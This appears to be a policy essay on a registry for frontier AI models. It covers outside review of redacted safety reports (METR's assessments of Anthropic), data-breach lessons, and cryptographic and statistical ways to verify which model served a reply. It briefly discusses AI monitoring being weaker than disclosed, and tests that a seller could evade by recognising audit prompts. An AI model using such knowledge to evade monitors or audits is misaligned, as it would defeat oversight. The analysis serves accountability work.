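*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gives METR's opinion of the private version of the report. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

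Even without details, that last finding gives people who had read only the public report a reason to trust the monitoring less, without revealing how to evade it. It also shows that the redactions, though they may all have been justified on security grounds, together gave readers too favourable a picture.

The review was fairly light. METR's staff worked only from the private report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions but not whether the evidence was accurate. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR changed some wording and clarified some points after Anthropic commented.

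### A factor of almost two

A second example is Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private report as less definite. The report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

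The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate. If section 1421 had applied, the exception for reasonable, good-faith statements would probably have protected the company. But the sentence is also compatible with a factor of 1.3, so readers had no way to know how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

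A registry could reduce this problem by asking for a central estimate and a range instead of a sentence. Even if the developer rounded both for the public entry, a reader would be unlikely to mistake "about 2, possibly more" for 1.3.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's larger study began in August 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. According to METR's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the staff saw training compute broken down by area, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

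On 5 November METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice explaining that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material, which they did. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted. According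 to Mowshowitz, one missing part was the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

The public evidence supports the conclusion only loosely. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A sceptic who preferred 1.4 could not learn from the published report why METR's staff settled on about two, because much of what persuaded them was redacted.

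### How a verdict checks a secret record

The public can partly check a confidential safety report if an outside reader sees the full text and publishes an opinion on it. From that opinion, the public learns whether the redacted text supports the published text. People still can't check the evidence themselves, but they can check the reader's past accuracy, methods and interests.

METR's other reviews show how much useful information an outside reader can report without disclosing secrets. In the first, METR (2025) found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified, on balance, the redactions in its report on sabotage by AI models, and that the public version marked them accurately. METR (2026) again had access to the unredacted text for a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. This kind of check would fix the main weakness of section 1421, under which only the developer compares the public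 and unredacted versions.

An outside reader can also report how much the secret part matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The November assessment has nearly the opposite notice. The public can therefore judge the *Frontier Risk Report* largely on its published evidence, but has to take much more of the November assessment on trust.

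Sometimes an outside review leads a developer to change its report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR (2026) published an updated review that accounted for them. But the February report only summarized some of the evidence it relied on, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. An outside reader who is supposed to check omissions needs explicit instructions to do so.

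The method works best for narrow questions. Two competent readers with access to Alder Reach's records should agree on whether Heron took 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train and whether the public summary mentions every failed test, but they might well disagree on whether Heron is safe. A different reader of the files behind METR's November study could have published a different number. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's own.

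Cotra (2026) takes this objection further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI is too young for outsiders to "verify" companies' claims, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to prove or disprove, and that the field can't develop safety standards at all if it relies on opaque judgments. Her argument is a good reason to publish the evidence behind any judgment of risk wherever possible. It is weaker for a registry's factual fields, where an outside reader would compare a filed number with a log.

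### Anthropic's reasons for withholding

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that the company can't share everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic offers evaluators deep access instead of publishing this information.

Anthropic said the redactions to the November study removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is partly an ordinary commercial reason, but it is also a safety argument for anyone who thinks faster competitors make AI more dangerous. McKernon and colleagues made a similar case for hiding compute figures. The argument applies better to a training method than to the pace of progress. Rivals learned from METR's headline that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before, which is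 probably the fact most likely to make them hurry.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the unredacted report and the reasons for the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because of commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating others. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

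Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that this did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He is right, because White's letter explains why competitors should not see the text, which is not a reason to withhold it from a committee of MPs. Anthropic's best remaining argument is that the committee might leak the material.

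### A reader whom the company invites

METR could read Anthropic's files because Anthropic allowed it to, and the company was also free to refuse outside testing. In September 2026, it declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Five weeks later, it announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the November study but wanted Congress to obtain the full report, and endorsed another writer's suggestion of a subpoena.

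The company also picks the outside reader. Anthropic's stated criteria include expertise and independence, and it rules out evaluators who hold its shares. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails any serious test of independence, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to step aside.

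METR's published verdicts are some evidence against the charge of softness. METR rejected the argument in Anthropic's February report and thought the company might already have passed its own warning threshold in July. Social ties evidently prevented neither finding. The objection that a company can revoke access is harder to answer. Under the October terms, Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, and outsiders can't count reviews that a company has blocked. An evaluator that wants to be invited back also has a reason to word its criticism gently, whether or not it does so.

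A registry law could keep the outside reader but make the reader much less dependent on developers. The registry's office would choose the reader, and developers would pay for the work through the registration fee. The law would guarantee the reader access and deny developers a veto. Developers could still request redactions to the reader's report, but the reader could always state that a conclusion rested on hidden evidence. New York's law requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators, but lets them choose the evaluators.

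Staff time would limit how often this could happen. METR's eleven-week study took about 27 person-weeks. One such study a year for each of ten developers would occupy about six people full time, and few people have the necessary expertise. A lighter review like October's, based on a single document, would be more realistic for each new model, with longer visits for developers whose summaries didn't match their files.

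Attackers also target outside readers. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed the organisation's systems over the internet. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An intruder can take much less from a reader who works at the developer's office and leaves the files there.

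## The 2024 breach of a US chemical security database

A government office that holds every developer's confidential record is a much bigger target than an outside reader with one company's files. A comparable US government database has already been breached. From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to part of the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT), which belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the agency that advises other US organizations on cybersecurity. Chemical facilities used this online system to file their security plans.

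### What the intruder may have seen

Facilities used the tool to comply with the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme meant to keep dangerous chemicals away from terrorists. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* lists five kinds of record that the intruder may have accessed, most of which have a rough counterpart in a model registry.

| CSAT record | What it could contain | Nearest field in a model registry |
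|---|---|---|
| Top-Screen survey | Facility's name and address; amount and concentration of each dangerous chemical; how the facility stores it | Data-centre locations and hardware |
| Security Vulnerability Assessment | Physical and computer security features, where they are, and possible weaknesses | Open security flaws |
| Site Security Plan | Fences, locks, alarms and computer controls, and how they deal with the weaknesses | Security measures |
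| Personnel Surety submission | Name, date of birth, and citizenship or gender of people seeking access to restricted areas; sometimes a passport number | Staff with access to the weights |
| User account | Account details of people who used the tool | Developer's contacts |

The intruder got in through a commercial remote-access device. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January, took the device offline and isolated it from the rest of its network. Investigators concluded that the intruder had used the device several times over two days. They found no sign that the intruder had gone beyond it or copied any data.

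CISA had encrypted everything in the tool and kept the keys where this kind of access could not reach them. This is a better reason for optimism than the lack of evidence of theft, which doesn't prove that nothing was stolen. The breach still counted as a major incident under federal law because of the number of people and organisations potentially at risk, and CISA notified all the programme's participants.

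CISA was slow to notify the facilities. Journalists reported the breach in March, and CISA then confirmed that it had taken two systems offline, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. CISA dated its letter to facilities 20 June, nearly five months after it found the intrusion, and until then plant managers who had missed the news had no particular reason to tighten security. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* describes the letter as the agency's first official disclosure.

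CISA advised facilities to maintain their physical and computer security. It told account holders to change the password on any other business or personal account where they had used the same one. Passwords are easy to change, but a company can't quickly move a storage tank or redesign a fence.

People whose names facilities had submitted for terrorist vetting between December 2015 and July 2023 could get 18 months of identity protection. CISA couldn't contact them directly because it never had authority to collect their addresses. It asked facilities to forward a letter or provide the contact details, but couldn't require them to do either. A registry that sensibly avoids collecting staff addresses would also be unable to contact staff directly, so the law should require developers to forward breach warnings.

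Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023. When the intruder broke in six months later, CISA was still storing security plans under rules it could no longer enforce.

### Why a registry would attract attackers

In September 2024, less than three months after CISA's letters, McKernon and colleagues cited the chemical programme as a precedent for governments storing sensitive information securely. They also cited failures, including the theft of federal personnel records and a break-in by a nun and two pacifists at a site that held 100 tons of enriched uranium. Their list of failures should also have included the breach of the chemical tool.

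An attacker with a readable copy of such a database could search for the most dangerous chemicals and compare the fences and alarms around them, instead of studying facilities one at a time. A thief with a copy of a model registry could likewise compare the security of every frontier developer and choose the weakest. Even if Alder Reach protected the fictional Heron 2.1 very well, its security plan could be stolen from a government office that protected its copy badly.

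Government systems remain vulnerable. In November 2026, the CIA and at least two other spy agencies discovered a breach that exposed some of their unclassified information (The Straits Times, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*, 2026). A source told Starks that no other systems were then at risk (*Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, 2026). The breach doesn't show that intruders can read the agencies' best-protected secrets, but a civilian office would probably run a model registry on an unclassified system too.

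### What attackers could learn without the registry

The harm from a leaked field depends partly on what an attacker could have found out anyway.

The locations of large data centres are barely secret, because buildings that use so much electricity are hard to hide. Heron's 60,000 chips would need something like 100 megawatts of power, including cooling. The research group Epoch AI publishes an open database of such sites, described in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. According to its *Methodology*, staff find the sites through news, company announcements and satellite images, then use images and permits to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. For example, TechSpot reports that the database's map shows the complex in New Albany, Ohio, where Meta is building its Prometheus data centre, with construction costs of $18 billion so far.

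A satellite image doesn't show which building holds a model's weights, and a few racks of chips in a rented hall may go unnoticed. A registry should therefore never ask exactly where a developer keeps the weights. It has little need for the other addresses either, because officials can consult the same public sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as a layer of independent verification because permits and company publications are not enough on their own. Officials could use the images to check whether a developer's stated computing capacity was plausible.

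The names of staff with access to the weights are more sensitive. Outsiders can assemble a rough list of a company's researchers from papers, conference talks and professional profiles, but would struggle to tell which of them can copy the weights. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service with a leaked list of staff with access would know whom to bribe, threaten or trick. Officials mainly need to know how many people have access, how the company vets them and how quickly it removes access when someone leaves.

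The chemical programme collected names because the government checked them for terrorist ties. McKernon and colleagues suggest that governments might do background checks on people with access to a model that poses a significant chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk. In that case, the developer could send the names straight to the agency doing the checks, and the registry would record only that the checks were complete.

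Security measures are the most damaging field to leak. An attacker can learn a little about them from a published safety framework, a security certificate or a job advertisement, but these rarely reveal flaws. Heron's record describes two open flaws, and a thief who read it could skip the slow work of looking for a way in, which is likely to be noticed. The description loses most of its value to a thief once Alder Reach repairs the flaws, but a plan of the whole security system could stay useful for years. The registry could record the date of the last outside test, the standard the tester used and the number of serious flaws still open, and leave the descriptions with Alder Reach.

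The sensitivity of dangerous-capability test results depends on the model and the level of detail. Anyone with an account can experiment with a released model, so a summary score adds little to what a patient attacker could discover. Results for an unreleased model, or for a version without safeguards, could help a thief decide which weights to steal. Full transcripts are more dangerous, and no registry needs to store them. If a tester got Heron to give useful advice on making a pathogen, the transcript would contain that advice, and a thief could use it without access to the model.

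### Keeping less in one place

The simplest way to protect a file is not to collect it. The 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues left the model and data files with developers, and the same reasoning applies to test transcripts, staff lists and descriptions of unfixed flaws. Alder Reach has to keep all of these anyway, so each copy it sends to the government is one more to protect. Inspectors could read them at its offices, and the registry would hold only a dated list of the documents and the name of someone who could produce them.

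As with the EU's model files, officials could not search across all developers, for example to find those vulnerable to a new way of stealing weights. They could instead phone each of the roughly ten frontier developers, so losing the ability to search seems acceptable. Phoning would be much less practical for a programme that covered every chemical plant in the country.

Having few developers also makes it easier to keep the confidential records offline. Chemical facilities filed their plans with CISA online, so the tool had to accept outside connections. Ten AI developers could instead deliver their few highly sensitive documents on encrypted drives, and officials could read them on computers that were never online. The public list of registered models must be online, but it can run on a server with no connection to the confidential records.

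Officials should divide any information they do keep between separate systems. If one system held the security summaries and another held the developers' names, with a code to link them, an intruder who copied only one would learn much less. CISA had taken some similar precautions, placing extra controls around each application in the tool. These controls may have helped confine the intruder to the first device, though CISA did not claim this.

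CISA's letter to individuals warned that the breach might have exposed the accounts of people authorised to see information about chemical facilities' weaknesses. A registry could reduce the number of accounts worth stealing by giving only two or three officials access to each developer's file. It could also log every time one of them opened the file, and keep the log on a separate machine so that an intruder could not alter it. The log wouldn't stop a theft, but officials could use it afterwards to tell Alder Reach, perhaps within days, which of its documents someone had opened.

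### Accident plans in supervised reading rooms

Secrecy can also go too far, as another US chemical programme illustrates. Under the Clean Air Act, facilities with large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals must file a risk management plan with EPA. Part of the plan describes how hypothetical accidents, including the worst case, could affect the surrounding area. People living nearby would want to read that part, but terrorists might also want to use it to plan an attack.

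In 1999, Congress restricted access to these scenarios and ordered the government to assess the dangers of posting them online and the benefits of public access. The government found that public access would give companies an incentive to prevent accidents, but that an online database would increase the risk of deliberate releases. In August 2000, the Department of Justice and EPA issued a rule meant to get most of the benefit without the database.

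According to EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), anyone can visit a federal reading room, show photo identification and read the scenarios for up to ten facilities a month, located anywhere in the country. People can also read the scenarios for facilities that could affect the area where they live or work. Visitors may take handwritten notes but may not make photocopies. At ten facilities a month, one person would need more than eight years to read the scenarios for a thousand. Most of the rest of each plan went online, without the details most useful for choosing a target.

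EPA also set up a lookup service where a parent can enter a school's address and learn whether it might be in an area that an accident could affect. The service doesn't show the accident scenario or name the facility, but it tells the parent which agencies can help identify the facility.

Hardly anyone uses the 55 reading rooms the government opened. The one at EPA headquarters gets most of the visits, and it had 36 from 2022 to 2024, according to EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*. EPA earlier asked several state and local agencies that can also show the scenarios to the public, and none had recorded a visit. EPA thinks a separate "Right to Know" website has made visits largely unnecessary. The appointment, the journey and the identity check surely put people off as well. EPA estimates that people use the lookup service 322 times a year, which is more but still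 very little for a whole country.

Neighbours have a strong claim to this information because they bear the risk and can press a company to store less of a chemical or plan how to shelter from a leak. Emergency services need it even more, ideally before they respond to a fire. In April 2013, an explosion at a fertiliser facility in West, Texas, killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. Federal investigators later ruled that the fire was set intentionally, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*. Supporters of openness and of secrecy can both cite the case, although it doesn't show that better access to the plans would have saved anyone.

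The 2000 rule lets state and local officials, including emergency planners, request the scenarios in writing for official use, and EPA encourages them to show residents the local ones. EPA expects only 38 agencies a year to make a request, out of 52 state offices and about 3,000 local committees, though some may already have what they need. A registry should send urgent warnings to the people who must act on them, without waiting for a request.

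EPA's lookup service is the part most worth copying. In a registry's version, a power company could select "industrial control systems" and learn whether any registered model had done well in tests of attacking them, along with the phone number of an official to call. It could then strengthen its defences without knowing which model or method was involved. The categories would have to be broad, because someone could piece together a test report by asking enough narrow questions, just as someone could trace the edge of a danger zone by entering enough addresses into EPA's service.

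Reading rooms would suit a registry less well. They slow down the copying of a large collection, but a visitor could memorise a single prompt that defeats Heron's safeguards. Approved researchers could still use the rooms to read long test reports if officials removed such prompts first.

### Announcing a weakness without describing it

Sometimes the public needs to know that a danger exists before the details are safe to explain. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about some of the cryptography that protects the internet. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

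The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and they do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In their statement, the companies urged everyone to switch to those standards and promised to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their own methods, and the exact dates of the discoveries.

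An organisation can follow this advice without knowing how the attack works. Two competing companies reported weaknesses, and the government referred to the discoveries in its own announcement on 2 December, so there is more than one company's word that the problem is real. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that US, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies had called for a faster switch. Outsiders still can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat, because neither the companies nor the government has revealed whether the weaknesses merely undermine some mathematical assumptions or break the affected standards completely.

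The disclosure was also messy. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a week of rumours in which people made increasingly dire guesses about the missing details. Some feared that banks and large parts of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks. The companies' joint reassurance came three days after the government's announcement and would have done more good on the same day.

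A registry could publish, along with the warning, how urgent a flaw is and what customers should do. If Alder Reach reported a serious flaw in Heron, the public entry might read: "Security flaw reported 3 December. Customers do not need to act. Repair due 20 December." Once the repair was finished, officials could consider releasing the details. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for releasing their own details. Two teams found weaknesses separately, and the companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, so others may well find the weaknesses before everyone has switched.

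## Certificates, logs and hashes: proving registration without opening the record

A registry can publicly prove that a confidential record exists and has not been changed, without revealing the record itself. McKernon and colleagues wanted AI models to have certificates that nobody could counterfeit, based on the ones that secure websites. The cryptography is well tested and costs little to run, but it cannot show whether the record was accurate to begin with.

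### How a browser checks a certificate

A website's certificate is a small file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. The key has two halves. The site keeps the private half and uses it to sign data, and anyone can check the signature with the public half, which is in the certificate. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser does roughly this:

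1. It compares the address in the certificate with the address the user is visiting.
2. It checks that the certificate has not expired.
3. It checks the authority's signature, if necessary following a chain of signatures back to an authority on its built-in list.
4. It has the site sign some data from the current connection, which requires the private key.

A fraudster who copies the bank's certificate fails the last check, which requires a signature made with the bank's private key. Anyone can copy a filing number like those displayed in Chinese apps and use it in another app, because the app doesn't have to sign anything.

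In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates. One covered all of Google's sites, and someone used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. The false certificate passed the standard checks because DigiNotar's real key had signed it. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and cancelled some of the certificates, but didn't warn the public. The fraud became public in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had extra built-in information about Google's own keys. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

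A valid signature shows which key signed a certificate, but not whether the key's owner meant to sign it. Google also had no way to know that a certificate in its name existed. In 2013, its engineers published a remedy called Certificate Transparency. Certificate authorities submit new certificates to public logs, which accept additions but not deletions or changes. A false certificate can still be issued, but the site's owner can find it by watching the logs. Chrome has required logging for new certificates since 2018.

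### Twenty hashes for a million entries

To keep its operator from deleting an entry unnoticed, a log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs and publishes the root.

To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The reader combines these hashes with the entry's own hash and checks that the result matches the root. A tree with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 levels, so the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds 32 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

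A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, but outsiders can detect this by comparing the signed roots they have received. In everyday use, browsers skip the 640-byte proof and accept signed promises from the operators of several logs that they will add the certificate soon. Other organisations monitor whether the operators keep those promises.

### The same system for a model

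For the fictional Heron 2.1, Alder Reach would send officials the confidential record and compute a hash of it. Officials would recompute the hash from the record and put it in the public entry, next to the model's name, its identifier (MR-0147) and its status. The registry would then sign the entry and add it to a public log.

Alder Reach could watch the log for false entries under its name, as Google watches for false certificates. The log would also constrain officials. If Heron caused an accident and an official secretly altered its record, the record would no longer match the published hash.

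A registry of frontier models hardly needs the tree, because at 120 records a year it would take more than 8,000 years to reach a million. Anyone could download the whole list in seconds, and a few universities and foreign governments could keep dated copies. The tree becomes useful if the registry grows to cover every downloadable model or every AI agent.

The signed entry could also work as a certificate. It would contain Alder Reach's public key, and the company's servers would sign each reply. A hospital's software could then automatically check that a reply came from the registered developer and that nobody had altered it on the way. That would make the 2024 proposal's duty to check much easier for buyers to meet.

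A registry could issue certificates that last a week and suspend a model by not renewing its certificate. Buyers wouldn't have to contact the registry for every request, so a server failure of a few hours would do no harm. But a suspension could take up to a week to reach every buyer, so the registry would still have to warn them directly in an emergency. Website certificates have moved in the same direction. They once lasted for years, but since March 2026 new ones have lasted at most 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029.

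### Why the hash needs salt

Although nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data, a guess at the data can be checked by hashing it and comparing the two hashes. Suppose the registry published the plain hash of Heron's parameter count, rounded to two significant figures. There are only 180 such numbers between 10^11 and 10^13, and a laptop could try them all instantly. An exact count would not be much safer. A good graphics card can compute about ten billion hashes a second, so it could try every whole number up to 10^13 in about 17 minutes.

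The remedy is to add a salt, a long random number, to the data before hashing it. With a 256-bit salt, a guesser would need both the right parameter count and the right salt out of about 10^77 possibilities. Alder Reach and the registry would keep the salt secret. To let an outside reader check the parameter count, Alder Reach would give them the count and the salt so they could recompute the hash.

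Each field should have its own salt. If the whole record shared one, a reader who received it to check the release date could also use it to test guesses at the parameter count. With separate salts, Alder Reach could open one field to a customer and another to a court, and keep the rest confidential.

A salted hash in a dated public log proves that the record existed by that date and has not changed since, but not that the record is true. If Heron took 4 × 10^26 operations to train and Alder Reach filed 2.4 × 10^26, the hash would match the false record. The hash would still be useful as evidence, because the company couldn't later pretend to have filed a different figure.

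Salted hashes also let a developer establish a registration date before launch without revealing the product. In June, Alder Reach could log a hash with no name attached, then publish the name and salt in September. Until then, readers would know only that someone had filed something.

### When two files are the same model

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the hash in the registry. A match shows that the files are identical, but a mismatch shows very little, because changing even one parameter in a trillion changes the hash completely. Fine-tuning the model or compressing it by storing each parameter less precisely also changes the hash.

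Compression can also change how a model behaves. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a version of the open model Qwen2.5-32B that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Its most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 83.2% for the original. A buyer might reasonably consider these the same model, but their hashes wouldn't show that they are similar. The registry would therefore need a list of hashes for the versions each record covers.

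Users of a hosted model can't hash its weights, because they see only its replies. A seller can save money by secretly running a smaller model instead. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) formalises this problem and tests several ways to detect a swap, including when the seller swaps the model for only some replies or recognises test questions.

Such swaps seem to be common in at least one part of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. The study found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. It then tested 24 endpoints from three popular services, each endpoint being a connection sold as one named model. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers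 to chosen prompts with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

The three services were not a random sample, so the failure rate is weak evidence about resellers in general. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but doesn't prove it. A reseller could also pass the test and later switch models.

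### Substitution tests and their errors

Honest sellers run the same model in different ways. They may adjust its randomness, discourage repetition or add hidden instructions, and a crude test would mistake any of these changes for the substitution of a different model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this difficulty. The auditor, who needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, sends the seller 200 prompts and uses the copy to measure how unlikely the claimed model would be to write each reply. The test adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch, such as a different randomness setting, then counts the replies that still look very unlikely and flags the seller if there are too many.

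The researchers tried the test on 26 honest endpoints for two open models. In repeated simulated audits of real replies, the highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. They then simulated sellers that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model. The test caught the seller at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and the median detection rate across all 16 was 99%. Two earlier methods, calibrated for the same range of honest settings, caught none of the main substitutes in the set-ups where the researchers tried them.

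The test was weakest at detecting swaps to the previous release of the same model. When the older model answered 10% of requests, the test caught the swap only 33% or 42% of the time for short replies, depending on who hosted the older model. For longer replies with default settings, it caught one host's version 69% of the time and never caught the other's. Even when that second version answered a quarter of the requests, the test caught it only 7% of the time. A seller that kept customers on last year's model might therefore escape detection, and this is probably the most tempting swap for a developer too.

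The test costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. Officials could afford thousands of tests, but they would have to treat each flag as a lead to investigate. If they audited 100 honest sellers and five cheats, at the worst measured false-alarm rate they would flag about seven honest sellers, more than the total number of cheats. A second audit with new prompts would clear nearly all seven.

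Outsiders couldn't use this test on Heron because only Alder Reach has its weights. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, propose a test that needs only a connection to the genuine model. The auditor repeatedly asks the seller's model and the genuine one to make a simple choice, such as a number, a letter or a colour. Models favour some answers over others, so the auditor compares the two patterns of answers.

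The evaluation covered 240 pairs, with each of 16 models standing in for every other. The test used 250 requests, cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and caught full substitutions at a high rate, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. But even minor changes to settings could trigger a flag for some models. A seller that recognised the short, unusual test questions could also send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one.

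Both tests can check a reseller. But if Alder Reach itself swapped Heron for a cheaper model, the tests would find no difference, because they use Alder Reach's own service as the reference. To catch that, officials would have to record Heron's typical answers to a set of questions when the model was registered, and keep the questions secret. Even then, a change in Heron's standard instructions might look like a swap.

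Signed replies would solve the reseller problem more simply than statistics. A reseller that answered with another model couldn't produce Alder Reach's signature, so the customer's software would reject the reply at once. It is harder to check whether the developer itself is honest.

### Proving which model replied

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. To use one, a model's developer first publishes a commitment, much like a salted hash, to the model's weights. The developer can then send each reply with a proof that the committed weights produced that reply.

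These proofs were very slow until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes (2,646 seconds) to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, built with academic and industry partners. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, it processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip for a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active. That is nearly 300,000 times as fast per token, though the hardware and the models differ.

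| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Cost compared with running the model normally | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Length of text in one proof | 1,024 tokens | Up to 16,384 tokens |
| Size of proof | 18.8 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
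| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

FlashProve and Sable prove different things. Solberg points out that FlashProve by default checks only the single most likely next token for a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. However, it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits open models like Qwen. Solberg is comparing a rival system with Sable, but also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and a larger model.

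FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the security of its design. Pogorelec reports that they do not promise that the paper, the checked design and the running code match exactly. An inspector would still have to compare them.

The usefulness of such a proof also depends on where the customer gets the commitment. A dishonest developer could commit to a cheap model, call it Heron and truthfully prove that every reply came from it. The registry is the natural place to publish the commitment. If an outside evaluator had tested Heron under the same commitment, customers would know they were using the model that was tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

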